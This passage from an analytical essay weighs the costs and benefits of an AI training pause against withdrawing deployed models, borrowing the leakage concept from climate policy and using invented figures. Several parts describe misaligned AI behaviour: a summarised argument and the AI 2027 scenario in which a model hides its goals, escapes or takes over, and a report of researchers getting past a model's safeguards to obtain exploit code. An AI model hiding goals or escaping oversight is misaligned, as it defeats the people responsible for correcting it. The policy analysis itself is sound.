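| 1% | 0.4% | 6.2 years |
| 2% | 0.8% | 2.8 years |
| 4% | 1.6% | none |

With these figures for transition risk, a two-year pause is better than an immediate launch unless successors would lower the yearly misuse risk by more than 1.8 percentage points. If that risk is now 1 per cent, they could not do so, because even ending misuse would lower it by only 1 point.

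Nobody knows the true value of $h$. One per cent a year may already be too high for a disaster as bad as losing control of a far more capable AI. Most misuse is much less serious, and a harm one-tenth as bad should count roughly one-tenth as much. Dividing both misuse figures in the main example by ten would lengthen the best wait from 6.2 to about 17.5 years.

Still, $h$ is probably much higher than it was when people first proposed a pause in 2023. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report, concludes that a leading model can now carry out every stage of a cyberattack on a real network by itself. It also cites reports from August that suspected Chinese attackers had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in another Asian country. In AISI tests that Mosk describes, Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises. It also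 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was actively defending the network. Freezing AI at this level would expose people to more danger than freezing it at GPT-4's level.

But the same tests count against the stronger claim. A year before Mythos Preview, no model could solve any of those expert-level exercises. Existing models became this dangerous because developers kept training successors, so anyone who thinks the next successors would reduce misuse has to explain why they would help defenders more than attackers. The best explanation is that developers could give defenders the new models first, as Anthropic did.

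That explanation works best for software security, where a company can use AI to find a flaw and then send a fix to millions of customers. It works less well for scams that target individuals, because they exploit people's trust, which a software update can't fix. It is weakest for biological weapons, because a model might help someone design one long before factories could produce enough vaccine. A pause could therefore increase cyberattacks while reducing other misuse.

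Exempting defensive models from the pause to avoid this would be difficult, because the same skills are used for attack and defence. Mythos Preview became able to find security flaws through better reasoning about code and greater independence, although Anthropic did not train it specifically for that task. Those are among the abilities that a pause is meant to hold back. PauseAI already proposes that regulators approve some training runs, but to let safety researchers study larger systems.

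## How is the leakage argument miscounted?

The net benefit of a pause is the harm it prevents minus the harm from any misuse it causes. Climate economists have long made a similar subtraction. They call the subtracted amount leakage, and they define it more exactly than people arguing about AI usually do.

### Leakage in climate policy

Suppose a country taxes carbon emissions. Its steelmakers' costs rise, some production moves to a country without the tax, and emissions there go up. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines the leakage rate as

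$$\text{leakage rate} = \frac{\text{increase in emissions outside the acting countries}}{\text{reduction in emissions inside them}}$$

If a carbon tax cuts emissions at home by 100 million tonnes and raises them abroad by 14 million, the leakage rate is 14 per cent and global emissions fall by 86 million tonnes. A leakage rate of 100 per cent leaves global emissions unchanged, and a higher rate increases them.

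Both halves of the fraction are measured against a world without the policy. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, compare each with a reference scenario. *International Trade and Carbon Leakage* (2013), a working paper from the US Congressional Budget Office, describes leakage as foreign emissions "that would not otherwise have occurred". If the untaxed country would have emitted 1,000 million tonnes anyway and now emits 1,014 million, only the extra 14 million is leakage. The 1,000 million is a coverage gap, meaning harm that a policy does not reach and that would have occurred without it.

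Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) report in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* that 38 such systems, which make companies hold permits for what they emit, covered about 23 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. The 77 per cent left uncovered is a good reason to want more climate policy, but the trading systems didn't cause those emissions.

Estimates of leakage vary widely. Across 310 estimates, mostly from economic models, Branger and Quirion found a typical range of 5 to 25 per cent and a mean of 14. The Congressional Budget Office gives a range of 1 to 23 per cent for policies that cover a whole economy. In the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, the rate ranged from −8 to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27. The IPCC also cites a model by Babiker with results from 25 to 130 per cent, depending on its assumptions, but points to real-world conditions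 that make the highest figures unlikely.

Studies of what happened after countries acted often find less leakage. An OECD working paper on manufacturing in 49 countries, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, puts the median rate at about 3 per cent and the average at 14. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of emissions trading on international trade, but found that companies shifted investment to places without such trading. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, still describe the rate as significantly uncertain. But most of these estimates are far below 100 per cent, so leakage usually takes away only part of the gain from climate policy.

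### What counts as leakage from a pause

Under a training-only pause, existing models are like the factories outside the taxed country. Misuse of them that would have happened without the pause is a coverage gap. Leakage is only the misuse that the pause causes, for instance because companies use their idle chips to serve more customers, or because defenders lack a better model they would otherwise have had.

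In the two-year example, the pause prevents 18 units of harm, of which 6 are misuse of successors and 12 are misalignment. People also do 20 units of harm with existing models, whether or not there is a pause. If the pause causes no extra misuse, its leakage rate is zero. If it causes 2 extra units a year, the rate is 4 ÷ 18, or 22 per cent, and the benefit falls to 14. Leakage reaches 100 per cent and cancels the benefit only at 9 extra units a year.

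The denominator must be what the pause actually prevents. If AI research continues at half its normal pace during the pause, the gain is only 12.8 units, and the same 4 units of extra misuse equal 31 per cent of it. That research counts as leakage only if the pause caused it. Otherwise, it reduces the gain from which leakage is subtracted.

Nobody has measured how large the leakage from an AI pause would be, and we can't infer its size from climate figures. Leakage is also harder to express as a single rate for AI than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, but a single rate for an AI pause depends on how heavily one weighs fraud against losing control of AI.

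### How critics overcount the harm

The simplest mistake is to treat the whole coverage gap as leakage. On this argument, the pause prevents 18 units of harm, but people do 20 units of harm with existing models while it lasts, so the world ends up 2 units worse off. But those 20 units would happen with or without the pause, so subtracting them from the 18 blames the pause for misuse it didn't cause. By the same arithmetic, a carbon tax that cut emissions by 100 million tonnes would be a failure if the rest of the world emitted more than that.

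This calculation is a reconstruction, since critics of a pause rarely give numbers. TechRadar's *Elon Musk wants to pause AI training* comes close to it when it says that during a six-month pause "no one will stop using Bing, Bard, and ChatGPT". But the article used this to argue that the chatbots needed more training because they so often got facts wrong. That is a better argument than the subtraction, because a pause is responsible for any errors that further training would have corrected, though not for the rest.

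A pause can also look harmful when it is compared with a shutdown instead of with continued training, which it replaces. Continued training leaves 56 units of harm and the pause leaves 38, so the pause is 18 units better. A shutdown that withdrew every existing model and worked perfectly would leave only the 18 units of misalignment harm, 20 fewer than the pause. Someone may have good reasons to prefer a shutdown, but the pause does not cause the 20 units of misuse harm that only a shutdown would stop.

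That version is also a reconstruction, but a related confusion appears in Londoño's *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londoño writes that pausing AI development would prevent governments from improving their services and "stop the unprecedented improvements in agricultural technology". He links to articles about AI that detects potholes and AI on small farms in Kenya. People already use these tools, and could keep using them and introduce them to more cities and farms during a pause on development. They would lose only what better models would have added. Londoño's argument is stronger for medical research, where later models might make discoveries that today's models can't. The two-year example counts only harms, so a full assessment would have to subtract such lost discoveries from the 18,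 but not the benefits of existing tools such as pothole detection.

A different error comes from the extra time today's models spend at the frontier. A pause keeps them there for two years, although new models would otherwise soon overtake them. People do 10 units of harm a year with today's models, so the pause appears to add 20 units of misuse. If the critic also forgets that people would have misused the successors, the only gain left is the 12 units of misalignment harm avoided, and the benefit comes out at 12 − 20 = −8.

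But without the pause, people would have done the same 20 units of harm, with old models or new ones, and another 6 with the successors' added abilities, so the benefit is again 18. This argument is also a reconstruction. Bostrom warns about prolonged exposure to existing dangers, which sounds similar but isn't the same mistake, because more advanced AI could have helped to reduce those dangers.

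### Many small harms and one large one

Counting incidents instead of harm can make a beneficial pause look harmful. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Bernie Sanders Urges Leading AI Companies to Pause Development Amid Safety Concerns* (2026), covers a letter in which a US senator asked companies for a pause. The entry is reasonable in a monitor that includes warnings of future danger, but a raw count would give it the same weight as a cyberattack on a hospital.

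Suppose each case of misuse in the example does a thousandth of a unit of harm, so the 26 units without a pause come from 26,000 cases. Suppose the 30 units of misalignment harm are the expected harm from a 3 per cent chance of one catastrophe that would do 1,000 units, and the pause lowers that chance to 1.8 per cent. Suppose also that the pause causes 3.5 extra units of misuse harm a year.

| | Without the pause | With the pause |
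|---|---|---|
| Cases of misuse | 26,000 | 27,000 |
| Expected number of catastrophes | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| Harm from misuse | 26 | 27 |
| Expected harm from misalignment | 30 | 18 |
| **Total harm** | **56** | **45** |

Counting events gives about 1,000 more with the pause, but when the events are weighted by severity, the pause prevents 11 units of harm. The numbers are invented and the mistake is a reconstruction, but a real tally of AI incidents would have the same problem, because it would leave out any catastrophe that has not happened.

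The result depends heavily on the weight given to a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would do only 100 units of harm, the pause reduces the expected harm from misalignment from 3 units to 1.8, and its net benefit is 0.2, which makes it barely worth having. Critics can argue for a lower weight or a lower probability, but they have to give reasons for it, and a count of incidents isn't enough to settle the matter.

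### When no gain on misuse becomes no gain at all

A pause leaves existing misuse unchanged, and some people conclude from this that it is useless. They overlook the 6 units of successor misuse in the example and the 12 units of misalignment, the kind of risk that Amodei mainly wants time to reduce.

Several critics of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter put present harms first, though few made quite this mistake. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, said that the letter's focus on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Her objection is better understood as a claim about leakage. Suppose campaigning for a pause used up the political attention that would have produced a law against AI fraud, and the law would have cut existing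 misuse from 10 units a year to 8. The pause would then be responsible for 4 units of misuse over two years, and its benefit would be 14. Making this argument would require evidence that the campaign displaced the law.

Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* goes further, treating wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography as the real threat and the danger to humanity as imaginary. If that is right, the misalignment row of the example is empty and the pause's benefit is only the 6 units of successor misuse. This disagreement is about the size of a risk, so correcting the arithmetic won't resolve it.

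Regulation can also address present and future harms together. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) responds to AI executives who called for a slowdown in September. Evan Greer, the group's director, distrusts them but wants strict regulation that holds companies accountable for harm they have already done "while also preventing future harm".

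### How defenders overcount the gain

Supporters of a pause can make the first mistake in reverse by counting the coverage gap as part of the gain. In the letter that the OECD's monitor lists, Sanders (2026) asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, partly because people had just used AI to create new viruses, which "in the wrong hands" could lead to bioweapons. But those people used AI that already existed, and Sanders did not ask the companies to withdraw anything. Adding the 20 units of existing misuse to the gain would raise it from 18 to 38, more than double its true size. Sanders does not make this calculation, and he may well have meant the viruses as a sign of what successor models could do. They are relevant evidence for that, though Londoño points out that the viruses attack bacteria and could help treat drug-resistant infections.

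It is also unsafe to assume that a pause won't change how people use existing models just because it doesn't cover them. A carbon tax doesn't cover foreign factories, but it reduces demand for coal and oil, which lowers their price everywhere, so the foreign factories burn more. Similarly, a pause could free chips that let more people use existing models. If this added 2 units of misuse a year, a defender of the pause who had assumed no change would report a benefit of 18 when the true figure was 14. Manheim's remark in *What's in a Pause?* that current systems won't be withdrawn does not rely on this assumption, since it describes only what a ban would cover.

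A pause can also reduce harm from activities it doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues cite a study of emissions trading in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, where companies cut emissions even at facilities outside the schemes. If developers spent a pause improving the safeguards on existing models and so prevented 1 unit of misuse a year, leakage would be −11 per cent and the benefit would rise to 20. An estimate of zero leakage therefore needs evidence, as any other estimate would.

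Defenders may also count postponed misuse as prevented for good. In the example, successors add an average of 3 units of misuse a year, and the pause lasts two years. When it ends, developers train the successors and people begin to misuse them. The example assumes that misuse then returns to the level it would have reached without the pause, so the pause prevents 6 units and its total benefit is 18. Counting ten years of the successors' misuse as prevented would wrongly raise those figures to 30 and 42. This too is a reconstruction. Astral Codex Ten avoids the error, observing that after a six-month pause "we're more or less where we are right now", apart from any progress on safety.

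Even the 6 units may not all last. If an overhang let AI advance in one jump after the pause, and unprepared banks and police allowed 2 extra units of fraud, the benefit would be 16. Postponing misuse still has some value, because a person who isn't defrauded for two years has gained something even if the danger then returns.

### Who keeps training?

The figure of 18 units also assumes that every developer obeys the pause. Some supporters of a pause don't expect this. Manheim wrote in 2023 that governments could not yet monitor an immediate, temporary pause, let alone enforce one. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, announces a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has set safety rules. The bill includes prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who violate or evade the pause, and a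 "corporate death penalty" for companies.

Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a developer breaks the pause and, within the two years, trains and launches the same successors that the world would have had without the pause. The expected benefit then falls by a quarter, from 18 units to 13.5. The lost 4.5 units are a coverage gap, because that harm would also have happened without the pause.

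A developer willing to break the law might also take less care. If its dangerous launch carried 50 units of expected harm instead of 30, the one-in-four chance would add 5 units. Those 5 are leakage, because without the pause a more careful company would have launched first. The leakage rate is 5 ÷ 13.5, or 37 per cent. The benefit is 8.5 units, less than half of what a defender of the pause would report if they assumed full compliance.

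Even if everyone obeyed a training rule, progress would not stop entirely, because models also perform better with more computing power when people use them. Tan raised this objection to PauseAI's campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum. A defender who expects the full 18 units therefore assumes both that everyone stops training and that stopping training is enough to stop progress.

Wider participation should reduce leakage. In the climate models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10 per cent of the world's emissions lowers the leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points. One study they cite estimates that if China joined the European Union's efforts, leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28 per cent to 3. An AI pause that included both the United States and China would likewise leave fewer places for researchers and investors to go. But a single AI developer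 outside the pause could still launch a dangerous model, whereas a country outside a climate agreement adds only its own emissions to the total.

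## Would withdrawing existing models as well do better?

In the two-year example, a perfect shutdown of existing models would leave 20 fewer units of harm than a training-only pause. No real shutdown would be perfect, and the example leaves out what people would lose by losing access to the models. A developer could also do the reverse of a training-only pause, keeping a new model from the public while continuing to train its successors. Something close to this happened three times in the first half of 2026.

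### Four policies

In this comparison deployment means access for customers, because a developer can keep using a model internally after cutting off everyone else.

| Policy | Misuse of existing models | Misalignment in successors | Defensive use | Ordinary benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and deployment continue | Continues | Danger arrives soonest | Defenders get existing models and successors, but so do attackers | Grow as models improve |
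| Only training stops | Continues | Danger arrives later, after more safety work | Defenders keep existing models but miss successors | People keep what existing models give them |
| Only deployment stops | Falls, except on copies that developers don't control | Danger arrives about as soon, with less public scrutiny | At most, selected partners keep the best models | Most disappear while the ban lasts |
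| Both stop | Falls, except on copies that developers don't control | Danger arrives later, after more safety work | Defenders lose existing models and miss successors | Most disappear while the ban lasts |

Stopping deployment mainly reduces misuse, and stopping training mainly reduces misalignment, so neither can replace the other.

### The restrictions of 2026

Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on February 24 and gave selected firms access in April through Project Glasswing. Four months after internal use began, it had still not released the model to the public.

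OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a shorter wait. OpenAI launched it as a limited preview on June 26 because two White House offices wanted to test its security before a wider release. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get access at first, and that the government was approving them "customer by customer". OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The government then approved a broad release, and the general public got the model on July 9, as Quartz (2026) reported that day.

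The third case was a true withdrawal. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners. Three days later the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1.

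The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit. If Anthropic's results are right, the withdrawal took almost nothing away from attackers, who could have used another model.

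Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have mostly the company's account. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on how to halt AI systems already in use, recounts Anthropic's objections that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also objects to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

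The argument about substitutes also applies to those customers, however. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most people lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model. Withdrawing a single model from a crowded market does little to reduce misuse and takes little away from users. Withdrawing every model would reduce misuse far more, but users would also lose far more.

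### Why a delayed release might backfire

In *Beware delaying public deployment*, Lifland (2026) argued in July that testing a model before public release may come too late to guard against misalignment. A company first uses a new model internally, including for research on its successors. If that model has unintended goals, it may build a successor that shares them. By the time the company tests the successor for release, the successor may be capable enough to hide those goals, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape from the company's computers.

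Lifland illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project. In late 2027 an AI that has fully automated a company's research builds a misaligned successor. By December the successor is superintelligent, and the heads of the company and the government defer to it. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, more than two years after people lost their chance to prevent it.

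He also worries about the gap between what companies have and what the public sees. If the public gets new models late, voters, officials and independent safety researchers also find out late what AI can do, and a few people have the most powerful systems to themselves. The gap grows with the length of the delay. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, as in the trend mentioned earlier, a four-month delay leaves the public with models that manage tasks about 40 per cent shorter than the company's best model can. At that rate, GPT-5.6's 13-day delay made a difference of about 5 per cent.

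The Hugging Face hack supports Lifland's point about timing, because it began in an internal test and a rule about public release would not have prevented it. A commenter on his post thought a takeover was much more likely to start from a model inside a company than from a public one. If that is right, restrictions on public release look even less useful against misalignment.

Lifland concedes that delay helps against misuse in the near term. Over roughly one to five years, he finds the effect unclear. Attackers would get dangerous models later, but fewer defenders could prepare, and people would have less experience of how criminals misuse them. A long delay followed by a sudden release could also catch society unprepared. In the longer term, he thinks delay probably makes misuse worse, though he doesn't consider the case conclusive. The greatest dangers may come from technologies that superintelligent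 AI invents, and protection against those would depend on how well society had handled AI in general.

He thinks the biggest downside of public release is that competitors can use a public model for their own AI research or train on its outputs, which brings dangerous AI closer. He guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this, but says he could easily change his mind.

Lifland's argument is weakest on cyber defence. He thinks that giving a model only to selected partners loses most of the benefits of a public release, and that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. But limited access seems to have worked well in Project Glasswing, where defenders found many more software flaws while attackers did not have the model. Limited access does much less to inform the public or spread power, and those benefits matter more to Lifland's case.

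Lifland recommends that companies and governments delay public deployment only if they also slow development and internal use. For models that can nearly automate AI research, he even recommends that companies release them to the public before using them for that research. A training-only pause fits this advice fairly well. Once developers have released the models they had already finished, the public has nearly everything the companies have, and the gap stays small while the pause lasts.

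### What developers cannot take back

Withdrawal works only on models that a developer still controls. A developer can withdraw a closed model by blocking access to it on its own servers, but anyone may have a copy of an open model. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) classes the release of a dangerous model's weights as almost impossible to reverse. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few in a single cluster can run it.

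Even closed models are hard to delete permanently. Training normally leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, as well as versions saved during training. A company could delete them all and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Barnett calls proving deletion an unsolved problem. The lack of proof hardly matters for fraud, since a fraudster cannot use a model that a company has locked away, but it would matter a great deal under a treaty, because each country would suspect the others of keeping a dangerous model.

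Suppose 40 per cent of existing misuse in the two-year example involves copies that nobody can recall. Withdrawal then prevents at most 12 of the 20 units, and the other 8 continue. The table compares the four policies on that assumption and leaves out any drawbacks of withdrawal.

| Policy | Misuse at existing capability | Added misuse from successors | Misalignment | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
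| Training and deployment continue | 20 | 6 | 30 | 56 |
| Only training stops | 20 | 0 | 18 | 38 |
| Only deployment stops | 8 | 0 | 30 | 38 |
| Both stop | 8 | 0 | 18 | 26 |

Stopping only training and stopping only deployment happen to leave the same total harm here, but the kinds of harm are very different. When only deployment stops, misalignment accounts for nearly four-fifths of the remaining harm. If Lifland is right that secrecy makes misalignment more dangerous, the figure of 30 is too low and stopping only deployment is worse than stopping only training. The estimate for stopping only deployment also assumes that nobody steals or openly releases a successor, an assumption less likely to hold the longer developers keep building them.

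The 12 units are a ceiling because criminals can switch models. Let $m$ be yearly misuse at existing capability, $T$ the length of the withdrawal in years, $u$ the share of misuse that already runs on copies nobody can recall, and $d$ the share of the remaining misuse that moves to those copies. Then

$$\text{misuse prevented} = T\,m\,(1-u)(1-d)$$

With $m = 10$, $T = 2$ and $u = 0.4$, withdrawal prevents 12 units if nobody switches and 6 if half of the remaining misuse moves. Writing scam emails doesn't take the best model, so $d$ could be close to 1 for fraud. For advanced cyberattacks, $d$ would be lower because open models are some months behind, although that gap would shrink during a pause.

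Defenders and ordinary users could also switch to open models, unless the law banned those too. Banks and hospitals would obey that ban but ransomware gangs would not, so it could leave attackers better equipped than their targets. Withdrawal would also take the model away from the firms in Project Glasswing before they finished their repairs.

A withdrawal that covered internal use could also damage safety research. If losing access to the models halved what researchers achieved during the pause, the pause would prevent 6 units of misalignment harm instead of 12. Those 6 lost units would cancel half of what withdrawal saves, which is itself at most 12 units. Exempting safety researchers would avoid most of this loss.

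Withdrawal improves on a training-only pause in this example only if its combined downsides are less than 12 units over the two years, or 6 a year. If half of the remaining misuse moves to open copies, the limit falls to 3 a year.

### Restricting part of a model

Developers can reduce misuse without withdrawing the whole model. Anthropic ended the dispute over Fable 5 by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead. But it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work.

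Anthropic treats biology similarly. Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research for the time being, and planned to give trusted researchers access. Lifland thinks refusals suit biology better than cybersecurity, because they can prevent biological misuse without hurting defenders much. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things.

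It therefore helps to look at who is asking. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share a model, but only vetted partners got the version with fewer safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited requests, used classifiers that can interrupt an answer partway through, and reviewed suspicious accounts across many conversations. Reviewing a whole account can reveal someone who splits an attack into innocent-looking questions, which checking each request separately would miss.

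Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI. This limit is relevant to misalignment as well as misuse, because competitors could otherwise use the model to build successors. At first, users could not see when the limit applied. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limit visible.

Suppose such measures blocked half the misuse of closed models in the two-year example. They would prevent 6 of the 20 units, half of what withdrawal could prevent at best, and customers would keep most of the benefits. Withdrawal could then prevent only 6 more units, so it would be harder to justify. Neither approach affects the 8 units from open copies, whose users can remove the safeguards. Reducing that misuse requires measures outside the models, such as better fraud checks at banks.

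### What companies and treaty drafts provide for

Existing models can become more dangerous during a training pause even if their capabilities stay roughly constant. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study of 12 AI companies' safety policies, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn that a developer may need new safeguards for an unchanged model because people find new ways to use it in attacks. They think companies should commit in advance to pausing development or deployment if they can't bring their controls up to the required level.

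Few companies promise anything so definite. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' policies against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so outsiders can't predict when a company would withdraw a model, or show afterwards that it should have. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published policy, but such vague wording makes a policy hard to break.

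The scores measure what companies have written down, and their practice can be better or worse. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training in 2026, although no law required it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only under a government order that it opposed, but it supports a legal process for blocking unsafe deployments.

The treaty proposals are more specific, and several come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley whose researchers think AI is on course to cause human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) proposed that governments prepare an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, technology and institutions they would need to halt dangerous AI worldwide. A halt could cover deployment as well as training. The switch could also have several levels, with different responses to human misuse and to an AI acting on its own.

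Six months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a full draft treaty that keeps existing models in use. It bans training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations, a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Further training of older models may use up to $10^{23}$ operations, a tenth of that limit. Developers could still adapt a model or improve its safeguards, but they could not make it much more capable through a large training run. The draft justifies this approach to open models on the grounds that governments can't feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public, but can prevent large modifications, which take far more computing.

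The draft would also require monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold one of the roughly one-terabyte open models that Barnett mentions. So even under this strict treaty, people could run the largest open models on unmonitored hardware.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how such treaties might end, also assumes a limit on the computing used for training. Even MIRI's researchers, who are among those most worried about advanced AI, would let people keep using today's models. Barnett's reasons are that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous and that letting people use them makes a halt cheaper and easier to support.

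But Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include any model that can substantially help to develop a directly dangerous one. In October, METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that some existing models may be approaching that level or have already reached it. If so, his plan would require governments to monitor how people use AI as well as how developers train it.

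### When withdrawal is worth its cost

Suppose a closed model is worth $30 billion a year more to its users than the next best tool, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone uses it to cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is then $100 billion a year. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the decision depends on comparing the model's added value with its expected harm.

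| Situation | Harm that withdrawal prevents a year | Benefits lost a year | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other model gives the same dangerous help, and safeguards don't work | $100 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion |
| Open models, though worse for ordinary work, leave 90% of the danger in place | $10 billion | $30 billion | −$20 billion |
| Safeguards already remove 90% of the danger, at a cost of $2 billion in benefits | $10 billion | $28 billion | −$18 billion |

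Withdrawal is clearly worthwhile only in the first situation, where it would be justified even if the yearly chance of disaster were as low as 0.3 per cent. Fable 5's situation in June looks more like the other two, at least by Anthropic's account, because other models could do what the Amazon researchers had made it do, and a new classifier could block the researchers' technique.

Officials may have to decide before they know which situation they are in. Suspending the model for 19 days, the length of time Fable 5 was unavailable, would cost about $1.6 billion on these figures. If the danger were real and the suspension fully prevented it, it would avoid an expected $5.2 billion in harm. A suspension would therefore be worthwhile if officials saw at least a 30 per cent chance that the first row described the model, even if they later found that it didn't. A two-year withdrawal needs much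 better evidence, because officials could find out within weeks whether the danger was real.

Everyday fraud is a weaker reason to withdraw a model, since criminals have many substitutes and honest users have a lot to lose. There is a stronger case for withdrawing a closed model that could help someone start a pandemic, if its safeguards failed and no open model could provide the same help. The developer would have to withdraw it before anyone stole or released the weights.

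Scher and colleagues conclude that governments should halt training before any model is too dangerous to leave in use, because they would otherwise have to control its use as well. This counts against a very late pause, which could begin when such models already exist. By then, open models may also be only months from matching them, leaving little time for withdrawal to work.
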